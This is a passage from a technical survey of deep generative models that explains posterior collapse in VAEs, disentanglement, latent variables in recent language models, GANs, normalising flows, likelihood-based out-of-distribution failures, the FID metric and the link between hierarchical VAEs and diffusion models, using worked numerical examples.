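*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) explains that the rate is the sum of the mutual information and the KL divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, so it is only an upper bound on the mutual information. An encoder that returned a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for every picture would have a high rate but store nothing about the pictures. A KL term above zero is therefore weak evidence of a useful code.

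Alemi and colleagues tested this on artificial data generated from a hidden binary variable, with enough noise that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. Their networks were flexible enough to fit the data with or without z. Training on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly but gave a rate of 0.0002 nats. Training the same networks to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which penalises any departure from a rate of 0.5, fitted the data equally well and gave a rate of 0.4999. The second model's codes formed two clusters that closely matched the true hidden variable. Results were essentially the same across dozens of random starting points. Alemi and colleagues knew the right rate because they had built the data, but nobody knows the right rate for photographs or text.

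### Why an imperfect encoder makes an empty code optimal

In the letter example, the ELBO is the same whether the model uses z or ignores it. Chen and colleagues argue that in practice the model ends up ignoring z, and they show this by treating the VAE as a scheme for sending messages.

Suppose a sender and a receiver share the trained model. The sender draws z from q(z|x), transmits it in a code fitted to the prior, and then transmits x in a code fitted to p(x|z). This takes −log p(z) − log p(x|z) nats. The sender needs random bits to draw z, however, and can take them from a second message. Once the receiver has decoded z and x, running the same encoder on x reveals which bits led to that z, and so recovers the second message. These recovered bits are worth −log q(z|x), which gives the method its name, bits-back coding. The net cost, averaged over z, is

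E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)],

which is the negative ELBO. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) draws the practical consequence that any method for raising the ELBO also shortens the compressed messages.

The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, so the negative ELBO, averaged over the data, is at least the entropy of the data plus the average divergence. If the decoder uses z, the posterior usually has a complicated shape that a Gaussian encoder cannot match, and the divergence adds to the loss, whereas if the decoder ignores z, the posterior equals the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. A decoder that can model the data without z therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by ignoring it. Earlier work had mostly blamed collapse on the difficulty of optimisation,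 but by this argument even a perfect optimiser would leave z unused.

### Keeping information in the code

KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues introduced, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The model starts out much like a plain autoencoder and stores information in z before the penalty takes effect. In their runs, the KL term rose quickly, dropped sharply as the weight increased, and then recovered slowly. Because the final objective is still the ELBO, annealing can help training avoid a bad early solution but cannot change which solution is best. Consistent with this, *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) observes that annealing usually needs to be combined with word dropout or early stopping, since otherwise the KL term still falls to zero.

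Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words with a blank "unknown" symbol during training. Chen and colleagues weaken an image decoder more selectively, by having it predict each pixel from only z and a small window of nearby pixels. The window is enough for texture, so only larger structure, such as the shape of an object, has to go into z. The choice of window therefore determines what the code stores. Their models also set records for likelihood on three sets of simple images, including MNIST. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argues that a restricted decoder cannot use its full modelling power, and instead trains z to encode an auxiliary representation of the image. Training then penalizes the information in z whether or not the autoregressive decoder uses it, so even an unrestricted decoder can only gain by using it.

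A third remedy, free bits, changes the objective to penalise only the part of the KL above a threshold. With a threshold of 2 nats, a KL of 1.5 adds no penalty and a KL of 5 adds a penalty of 3, so once the KL is below 2, emptying the code further does not reduce the penalty. Alemi and colleagues' method is similar and penalises departures from a target rate, but *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that such a penalty does not guarantee that training reaches the target.

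Collapse also happens in models with very weak decoders, for a different reason. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (Lucas et al., 2019) studied VAEs with linear encoders and decoders, whose exact likelihood can be computed. Consider data with variance v and a decoder x = wz + noise, with the noise variance fixed at s². The model's variance is w² + s², so the likelihood is highest at w² = v − s² if v is larger than s², and at w = 0 otherwise. With v = 0.5 and s² = 1, the noise alone varies more than the data, so the model ignores z even when the exact likelihood is maximized instead of the ELBO. Lucas and colleagues proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood, and they found that the noise level also helped to explain collapse in deep Gaussian VAEs. The remedy is to learn the noise variance or set it lower.

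### Beta-VAE and disentanglement

A code can contain a lot of information and still be hard to use. Researchers call a code disentangled if each latent number corresponds to one factor of variation, such as the slant of a digit or the width of its strokes. The best-known attempt to learn such codes without labels is the beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2017. It minimises D + βR, which is the ordinary negative ELBO when β is 1. In the letter example, storing the letter gives a total of 2 at β = 2 and 0.5 at β = ½, while ignoring z gives 1 in both cases. A β above 1 therefore favours codes that store less, and a β below 1 favours codes that store more. Higgins and colleagues used values above 1 because they hoped that stronger pressure towards a prior with independent components would lead the model to give each independent factor its own latent number.

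Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. A Gaussian prior gives the simplest case. Suppose z₁ controls slant and z₂ controls stroke width, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are u₁ and u₂. A second decoder can take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and then run the first decoder. It generates the same pictures with the same probabilities, but each of its latent numbers affects both slant and width. No one can therefore tell from unlabelled pictures alone, however many there are, which decoder is disentangled. The theorem extends this to any prior with independent components and at least two latent numbers, using more general transformations than rotations.

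The proof assumes no labels and no restrictions on the model or the data, but real VAEs do have restrictions. For example, an encoder that treats the latent numbers as independent fits some rotations of the code better than others, though the best-fitting rotation is not guaranteed to separate slant from width. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and that they could not reliably identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

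Later work added the missing information. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) showed that a VAE can recover the true latent variables, up to simple transformations, if the prior varies enough with another observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. In the same year, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of images sharing some factors can replace explicit labels. Zhang (2026) reports in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* that supervision separates the semantic roles in sentences, such as who acts and what is acted on, better than unsupervised training of the same kind of network.

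### Latent variables return to language models

Language models became far stronger after 2015 without latent variables of this kind. They generate text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) using a network design called the transformer. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 reintroduced latent variables for quite different purposes.

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) uses z for decisions about a whole text. An ordinary model trained on film reviews has no explicit variable for whether a review is negative, so at each step it has to infer the kind of review from the words it has already produced. Fleuret argues that this makes the computation needlessly complicated and that a few badly chosen words can make the rest of the text go wrong. The Free Transformer adds a random value for each token, one of 65,536 possibilities, halfway through the network's layers. During training,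 a small encoder that sees the entire text chooses these values, and during generation the program draws them uniformly at random. Free bits, applied to each token separately, prevent collapse.

The threshold must not be too high either. Fleuret trained small models on lines of 64 characters that contained a block of eight identical letters at a random position, plus scattered noise. With a threshold of 1/64 bit per token, the model behaved as if it had no z. With 1/8 bit, the code stored the position of the block, and with 1 bit it stored the position and the noise. With 8 bits, the encoder copied the whole line into z, and the decoder then failed during generation, when z was random. The same failure appeared in large language models at 4 bits per token. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters needs about 2.6 bits to encode a token, so 4 bits are enough to pass the whole text through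 z.

Fleuret's largest test compared two 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, one of them with half a bit of z per token. With z, the score rose from 26.8% to 29.9% on a programming test, from 59.2% to 62.3% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 70.7% to 74.8% on common-sense questions. Most of the other tests, including reading comprehension and factual recall, hardly changed. The encoder added about 3% to the computation. In shorter runs, the baseline scored 35.6% on the common-sense test, while models with a quarter, a half and one bit scored 29.2%, 45.0% and 34.6%. This pattern looks partly like noise, which is a reason for caution about individual gains.

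Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use latent vectors to save computation. An autoencoder compresses each chunk of four tokens into one vector, and a transformer predicts the next vector, so it needs a quarter as many steps. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) used a similar method, predicting a shorter sequence of discrete codes and decoding it in parallel. In the 2025 system, the chunk decoder receives only the vector, so the vector must encode the whole chunk. A plain autoencoder can restore over 99.9% of tokens from ten numbers, but small errors in those numbers produce unrelated words. Shao and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, which spreads each code over a small region.

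Even this weak penalty made 71 of the 128 latent dimensions collapse into pure noise. The language model's score fell from 3.99 to 3.48 on BrierLM, a measure of prediction quality computed only from the model's samples (higher is better). Shao and colleagues then stopped rewarding reductions in a dimension's KL below 0.5 nats, a form of free bits. This raised the score to 4.13, and randomly dropping tokens and latent values during training raised it to 4.70. In the main comparison, their 371-million-parameter model used 44% less computation for training and 34% less for generating text than a 281-million-parameter transformer. It scored 5.72 against the transformer's 6.05, which they call comparable. Their next larger model scored 6.58 with slightly more computation than the transformer, so their approach has a modest advantage at this scale.

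*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) uses z to represent uncertainty inside the network. Small latent variables replace the ordinary units in part of each layer, and running the model several times shows how much its predictions vary. An extra training term keeps the average size of the latent means within a chosen band. On about 20,000 writing prompts with stories, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, was 105.3, compared with 119.0 for a matching ordinary model. Calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, was higher, at 0.051 compared with 0.035, which is disappointing for a method meant to represent uncertainty. The latents in the second and third layers had almost no KL, so they collapsed despite the extra training term. The ordinary model began to overfit after three passes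 through the data, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come simply from the regularising effect of noise.

Adding z to a finished language model makes collapse especially likely, because the model starts out ignoring z. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) wanted z to select among ways of solving a problem, such as different sorting algorithms. Their objective gives more weight to tokens that had low probability under the original model, since those tokens often determine which method a solution follows. On artificial tasks with known strategies, they report that the codes matched the strategies and kept their meaning across problems, while the standard ELBO left z unused. They could also read the strategy from the original model's hidden activations before adding any latent variable, so the model had learned this structure without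 a latent code.

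## Why a good likelihood does not guarantee good samples

A VAE can generate poor images even when its latent code holds a lot of information. Early VAEs trained on photographs reached competitive likelihoods, but their images were blurry. Some researchers blamed the decoder's simple noise model, and others blamed maximum likelihood itself. Which explanation is right also matters for language models, because they too are trained by maximum likelihood.

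### Blur and the decoder's noise model

Early VAEs commonly used a Gaussian decoder with the same fixed variance for every pixel, so maximising the reconstruction term was the same as minimising squared error. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that if several pictures share a code, the output with the lowest average error is their mean. Suppose half of the pictures with a given code have a black-and-white edge one pixel further left than the other half, so that one pixel is 0 in half of them and 1 in the rest. An output of 0 or 1 for that pixel has an average squared error of 0.5, while a grey 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The decoder therefore learns to draw grey there, which blurs the edge.

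Sampling properly from this decoder would add independent noise to each pixel, so the edge would still be blurred and the image would also be grainy. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that most published pictures from deep generative models showed the decoder's mean without this noise.

Kingma and Welling explain the blur by the direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving real data too little probability, but only slightly for putting probability where there are no data, so a model that cannot fit the data exactly spreads its probability too widely. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) had argued that the blur comes from the Gaussian decoder rather than from maximum likelihood, because the decoder averages the different pictures that share a code when it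 cannot represent them all. The two accounts are compatible, since the Gaussian decoder makes a perfect fit impossible and the direction of the divergence determines what kind of error results. Both lead to the same remedy, a more flexible model.

A VAE that learns its noise variance can still produce poor samples. In the experiments of *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024), a model with a fixed variance and a KL weight of 10 produced reconstructions and new pictures that were equally blurry. A model with a learned variance and the ordinary KL weight had a high likelihood and fairly clear reconstructions, but its new pictures were still blurry and unrealistic. A plausible reason is that low noise lets the encoder's distributions shrink, which leaves gaps between them like those in the plain autoencoder.

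### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p_data‖p), which is an average over the data. It grows very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the data contain. Generating things the data lack adds no term to the average, and raises the divergence only by leaving less probability for real data. The reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖p_data), averages log [p(x)/p_data(x)] over the model's own samples. It grows very large if the model generates samples unlike any data, but it has no term for data that the model never produces.

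Suppose half the data come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), and the model is a single Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Its average log-likelihood is −½ log(2πv) − E[(x − m)²]/(2v), which is highest when m and v equal the mean and variance of the data, so m = 0 and v = 1 + 3² = 10. Minimizing reverse KL instead places the Gaussian close to one of the two peaks. The table compares the two fits, with divergences in nats.

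| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

The wide Gaussian puts a quarter of its samples between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the data lie. The narrow one produces only plausible samples but misses half the data, which gives it a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, proves more generally that when peaks do not overlap, a model that reproduces just one peak, of weight π, has a reverse KL of −log π. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, dropping the smaller peak gives a reverse KL of 0.105 nats, whatever that tenth of the data contains.

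A mixture of two Gaussians could make both divergences zero. The direction of the divergence matters when the model cannot match the data, as with a VAE's Gaussian decoder.

Nobody can compute p_data(x) for a generated photograph, so researchers use reverse KL mainly where they can evaluate the target distribution, at least up to a constant. The VAE's encoder is an example. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is a reverse KL, averaged over the encoder's distribution, so a Gaussian encoder tends to fit only one of several possible explanations of a picture. Reinforcement learning of language models also uses reverse KL, and it can reduce the variety of their output.

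### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow and colleagues dispensed with the likelihood altogether. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator G turns random noise z into a picture, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a picture is real. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

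For a fixed generator whose pictures have density p_g, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x)). For example, D is 0.8 where real pictures are four times as dense as generated ones. Substituting this formula into the objective gives 2·JS(p_data, p_g) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p_data and from p_g to an equal mixture of the two. This divergence is zero only when the distributions match, and D is then ½ everywhere.

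Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Early on, the discriminator rejects generated pictures with near certainty, so log(1 − D) is almost flat and gives the generator little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D instead.

GANs became known for sharp pictures. The discriminator can spot a fake by its blurred grey edges but not by a crisp edge half a pixel out of place, so it can ignore harmless shifts that squared error penalises. The usual failure is that the generator covers only part of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the "Helvetica scenario", in which many values of z lead to the same picture. Suppose a tenth of the real digits are 1s and the generator draws only 1s. The best discriminator gives each 1 a probability of 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 of being real, so it detects the imbalance. But the generator may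 respond by switching to 7s, and the discriminator then has to adjust. According to *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), theoretical work also shows that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect missing modes (peaks of the data distribution).

The evidence is mixed on whether a divergence that behaves like reverse KL explains both the sharpness and the dropped modes. In the two-peak example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.13 for the wide Gaussian and 0.22 for the narrow one, so the wide Gaussian fits better by this measure. With a different mixture, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, found that minimising the same divergence gave a Gaussian on a single peak. Goodfellow, in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), describes a GAN objective that approximates forward KL and concludes that the choice of divergence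 does not explain the sharp samples.

A GAN has no explicit p(x), so we cannot directly measure how well it fits new data. It also trains two networks against each other instead of steadily improving a single objective, and this training may never converge. Ordinary backpropagation cannot train the generator to output discrete symbols such as words, because no gradient passes through them.

### Normalising flows and autoregressive image models

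A normalising flow keeps the exact likelihood by using an invertible network. The network f maps a picture x to a code z of the same size, to which the designers assign a standard Gaussian density p_z. Then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. If x is a single number and f(x) = 2x, the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at 2x. To sample, one draws z from the Gaussian and inverts f to get x.

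For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix ∂f/∂x has 3,072 rows and columns, and a general determinant of that size would be too slow to compute at every step. Many flows therefore use coupling layers, which leave one part of the picture, x_a, unchanged and transform the rest:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)).

Here t and s are the outputs of an ordinary neural network. The layer is easy to invert because x_a is still available to recompute them, and its log-determinant is the sum of the values of s. However, this approach restricts the choice of layers, and the code cannot be smaller than the picture.

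Autoregressive image models such as PixelCNN have no latent code. They write p(x) as the product of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all the pixel values, which again gives an exact likelihood. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that they produce sharper images than VAEs with Gaussian decoders. Each pixel depends on those already drawn, so once the model has started an edge, it doesn't need to average over the edge's possible positions. These models also maximise likelihood, so their sharpness is good evidence that the VAE's blur came from its decoder. However, sampling is slow because the model must draw the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour picture one at a time, whereas a GAN produces the whole picture at once.

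### Likelihood without good samples, and the reverse

Theis and colleagues show that likelihood and sample quality can come apart in both directions. Let p be an excellent model of photographs and q a source of pure static. Build a new model that uses p for 1% of its samples and q for the other 99%. Nearly everything it generates is worthless, but

log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100.

The loss is at most 4.61 nats per picture, or about 0.002 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 color photograph. Different models' log-likelihoods on such photographs can differ by thousands of nats, so this loss would hardly show.

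A model can also produce good samples but have a poor likelihood. One that stores its training pictures and returns one at random with imperceptible noise produces samples that look perfect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 0.1 per pixel value, the squared-error term subtracts 3,072 × 0.1²/(2 × 0.01²), or about 154,000 nats, from the photograph's log-likelihood. A model that picks every pixel value uniformly at random would give the photograph a far higher likelihood. Using the model of stored pictures as q in the 99% mixture gives both a good likelihood and realistic samples, although the mixture still mostly repeats its training data.

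These constructions are artificial, but they also show that a model with poor samples can be useful. Suppose someone uses the model made of 1% p and 99% static to classify a real photograph. By Bayes' rule, the odds that p rather than q produced the photograph are p(x)/(99q(x)). If the photograph's log-probability is 1,000 nats higher under p than under q, the factor of 99 is negligible, and the classification depends almost entirely on p. Bad samples are therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn what a later task needs.

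Looking at samples can also reveal a malformed face, but no one can look through enough pictures to notice that a tenth of the data is missing. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) argues that sample quality was a reasonable guide to density estimation while most models maximised likelihood, but not once models could drop modes. Comparing samples with their nearest training pictures is also a weak test for copying. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a small photograph by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour in squared distance.

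Early GAN papers estimated likelihoods by placing a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and measuring the density of test pictures under the sum, a method known as Parzen windows. Goodfellow and colleagues reported 225 nats on MNIST with this method, against 138 for a deep belief network. Theis and colleagues found that samples from the true distribution scored 243, while samples from a crude model based on k-means clustering scored 313, so these scores are a poor guide to which model is better.

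### Higher likelihood for the wrong pictures

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, though a model that has learned what animals and vehicles look like should presumably do the reverse. The table gives bits per dimension, the negative log₂-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

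| Training set | Test pictures from the same set | Test pictures from another set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The CIFAR-10 gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

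Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less. Similarly, a Gaussian fitted to widely spread points has its highest density in the middle. Making pictures greyer reduced their variance and raised their likelihood, as expected under this explanation.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) adds that samples from a high-dimensional distribution need not lie where its density is highest. Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, yet the density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at that distance. This explains how a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher density to house numbers than to its training images without ever generating a house number, but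 not why it assigns them such a high density. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so an accurate model should assign them almost no density. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts that later critics attribute the failure to errors in the fitted model.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) shows how a small error can produce a high density. Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability on pictures that vary in fewer directions than the training data. These pictures occupy so little volume that their density can exceed that of the pictures sharing the other 99.9%. The error barely affects the model's samples or its training objective.

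The design of the networks helps to explain why simple pictures receive high likelihoods. In a coupling layer, if −t(x_a) predicts x_b accurately, x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero. The layer can then multiply it by a large exp(s), which raises the likelihood without moving the code far from the Gaussian's centre. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows make these predictions largely from neighbouring pixels, and that a flow trained on clothing predicts the missing pixels of digits just as easily. Flows explicitly trained to tell two datasets apart could do so, which means the obstacle was ordinary training rather than capacity.

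*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood falls as a picture's compressed file size grows, so regularly that file size could almost replace likelihood. Correcting for file size makes unfamiliar pictures much easier to detect. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, also favor simple pictures. When they trained an autoregressive model on a single complicated picture, its ranking of the CIFAR-10 test pictures still correlated at about 0.95 with that of the model trained on the full set. A shortage of complex training pictures therefore cannot be the cause. They do not claim to know why networks favor simple pictures.

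*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) makes the more basic objection that densities depend on how one records the data. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If one records x² instead, the density at the first is nine times the density at the second. This cannot be the whole explanation for the house numbers, because the PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments showed the same effect while assigning probabilities to discrete pixel values, and those probabilities do not change with the scale.

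Likelihood adds up how predictable every pixel is, and what a picture depicts contributes very little to the total. Glow used 3.464 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a typical CIFAR-10 test picture, or about 10,600 bits in all, while identifying which of the ten classes the picture belongs to takes at most 3.3 bits. A model can therefore improve its likelihood a great deal by learning texture and colour while learning almost nothing about objects. This weakens the case that training on pixel likelihood will lead to general ability, at least until the model has learned most of the local detail.

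### The Fréchet inception distance

Since GANs have no likelihood to report, researchers needed a score that they could compute from samples alone. The standard one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in 2017. One passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated pictures through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal features. One then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

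FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

With a single feature, FID is (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better. A generator that drops modes usually changes the mean or the spread of the features, so FID can detect some missing variety as well as poor pictures.

FID compares only the means and covariances of features. *MIND* (2026) points out that very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. If the feature were the number x in the two-peak example, the wide Gaussian N(0, 10) would have a perfect FID of 0, even though a quarter of its samples would fall where there are hardly any data. The narrow N(3, 1) would score 13.7. A generator that returned stored training pictures would also score well.

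The features also cause problems. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a classifier learns to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice at once. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work in which FID rated diffusion models' pictures of faces lower than human judges did. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), changing the resizing method can shift the score by several points on identical pictures. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that degrading the pictures can improve the score.

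The score also depends on the number of samples, because the covariance matrix has about two million separate entries to estimate. Evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000 pictures, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that bias can still affect comparisons between models at practical sample sizes. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that the score's behaviour depends on which real pictures serve as the reference, even when they replaced Inception-v3 with another feature network or changed the distance formula. FIDs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same reference pictures, sample size and image processing.

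## Diffusion models as autoencoders with many noise levels

Early VAEs produced blurry pictures. Extra layers of latent variables can remedy this by making the model more flexible. A diffusion model uses perhaps a thousand such layers, and its encoder only adds noise.

### Stacking latent layers

A hierarchical VAE has several latent layers z₁, …, z_T, like the 2014 model of Rezende and colleagues, and generates a picture from the top layer down:

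p(x, z₁, …, z_T) = p(z_T) p(z_{T−1}|z_T) … p(z₁|z₂) p(x|z₁).

Each step is a plain Gaussian, but together they can produce complicated distributions. For example, if the sign of one number in z₂ determines whether the digit is a 1 or a 7, the values of z₁ can form two separate clusters.

The encoder has to infer all these layers from x. The obvious design works upwards, computing z₁ from x, then z₂ from z₁, and so on. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, report that models with such encoders could typically use no more than two latent layers, because the upper layers suffered posterior collapse. They argue that the encoder lacks information it needs. The posterior for z₁ is proportional to p(x|z₁) p(z₁), and p(z₁) depends on the decoder's upper layers, which an upward encoder does not use.

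*Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues, 2016) gave the encoder this information. A first pass runs up from the picture and computes an estimated mean and variance for each layer. A second pass runs down from the top and combines each layer's estimate with the decoder's prior for that layer, weighting both by their precision (one divided by the variance). If the prior is N(0, 1) and the estimate from the picture is N(2, 1), the result is N(1, 0.5), the exact posterior in the earlier one-number example.

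On MNIST, an ordinary VAE did not improve with a second latent layer. With KL annealing and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a minibatch, it improved with up to three layers, and the ladder VAE improved with up to five. The ladder VAE's lower bound on the test log-likelihood was −85.23 nats, against −87.49 for the best ordinary VAE. A tighter estimate using 5,000 samples gave −82.12 and −82.74. Most of the gain in the bound therefore came from a more accurate encoder, and about 0.6 nats came from a better generative model. On photographs of toy objects, no model improved beyond three layers.

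According to *BIVA* (2019), very deep ladder VAEs still suffered collapse. They were also unstable. The decoder in a hierarchy learns the prior for each lower layer, so its distributions can drift away from the encoder's, and the KL penalty for the mismatch has no upper limit. If both give a latent variable the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the decoder's mean by 1 raises the penalty for that variable from 0 to 50 nats. The resulting steep gradient can push the parameters to values from which training does not recover.

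Vahdat and Kautz (2020) reduced this problem in *NVAE* by having the encoder output an offset from the prior instead of an absolute position, so the encoder's distribution moves with the prior. They also penalised layers that amplify small changes in their input. NVAE reached 2.91 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and generated faces at 256 by 256 pixels, which Vahdat and Kautz believed no earlier VAE had done successfully.

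Child (2020), in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, suspected that VAEs had worse likelihoods than autoregressive models simply because they had too few layers. An autoregressive model is a special case of a hierarchical VAE in which each pixel value has its own latent layer, the encoder copies the values into the layers, and the prior predicts each layer from those before it. Such a model needs 3,072 layers for a 32×32 colour image. Fewer layers are enough if many details are independent once the overall layout is fixed, because one layer can generate them all at once.

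To test the effect of depth, Child kept the network at 41 million parameters and changed only how many layers depended on one another. Increasing the number of these layers from 3 to 48 lowered the test loss on small ImageNet photographs from 4.30 to 3.95. A 45-layer model reached 2.87 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.92 for PixelCNN++, and the very deep VAEs generated pictures thousands of times faster than a PixelCNN. In a model of faces, the low-resolution layers held less than 1% of the latent variables but almost completely determined the global features. Training was still fragile, and the size of the gradient could reach 10¹⁵. Child prevented most failures by skipping updates with extreme gradients, which made up fewer than 0.01% of all updates.

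### Replacing the encoder with noise

*Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (Pauline, Höppe et al., 2025) describes two further difficulties with hierarchical VAEs. Reaching one latent layer during training requires running the encoder through the layers before it. There are also infinitely many ways to arrange the intermediate layers between the data and the prior, so training can drift between them.

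Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues removed both difficulties in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) by fixing the encoder in advance. In the Gaussian version, each step shrinks the picture slightly and adds a little noise. With x₀ for the picture and x₁, …, x_T for its increasingly noisy versions,

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t × fresh Gaussian noise,

where β_t is a small variance that the designers choose. These steps combine into one. If a_t = (1 − β₁) × … × (1 − β_t) is the fraction of the signal's variance that remains after t steps, then

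x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε,

with a single draw ε from a standard Gaussian. A program can therefore produce any x_t directly, without simulating the steps before it.

At a signal fraction of 0.25, a value x₀ = 2 and a noise draw of −1 combine to give x_t = 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × (−1) = 0.134. Using the true noise recovers the original, (0.134 + 0.866)/0.5 = 2, while a guess of −0.8 gives 1.65. At this noise level, any error in the noise estimate becomes an error 1.73 times as large in the estimate of x₀. The factor is almost 10 at a signal fraction of 0.01 and 0.1 at 0.99.

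The encoder is fixed, so only the decoder has parameters to learn. Bayes' rule determines the correct reverse process, so the decoder's target does not change during training. When the encoder's steps are small, each reverse step is also approximately Gaussian, so a simple decoder distribution is adequate. The encoder cannot learn to ignore its input, which is how posterior collapse usually happens. By the last step, it turns every picture into nearly the same standard Gaussian, so there are no gaps between the codes and new samples start where the decoder has been trained.

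The tradeoff is that a diffusion model has no compact code. Each x_t is as large as the image, and x_T contains almost no information about it. Whatever the model learns about objects must therefore be in the decoder's weights and internal activity.

### From the ELBO to a noise-prediction error

The noisy versions x₁, …, x_T are latent variables, so the usual bound applies:

log p(x₀) ≥ E_q[log p(x_T) + Σ_t log (p(x_{t−1}|x_t) / q(x_t|x_{t−1}))].

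Here q goes towards more noise and p goes back. To compare them in the same direction, apply Bayes' rule with x₀ known. For t > 1,

q(x_t|x_{t−1}) = q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x₀) q(x_t|x₀) / q(x_{t−1}|x₀).

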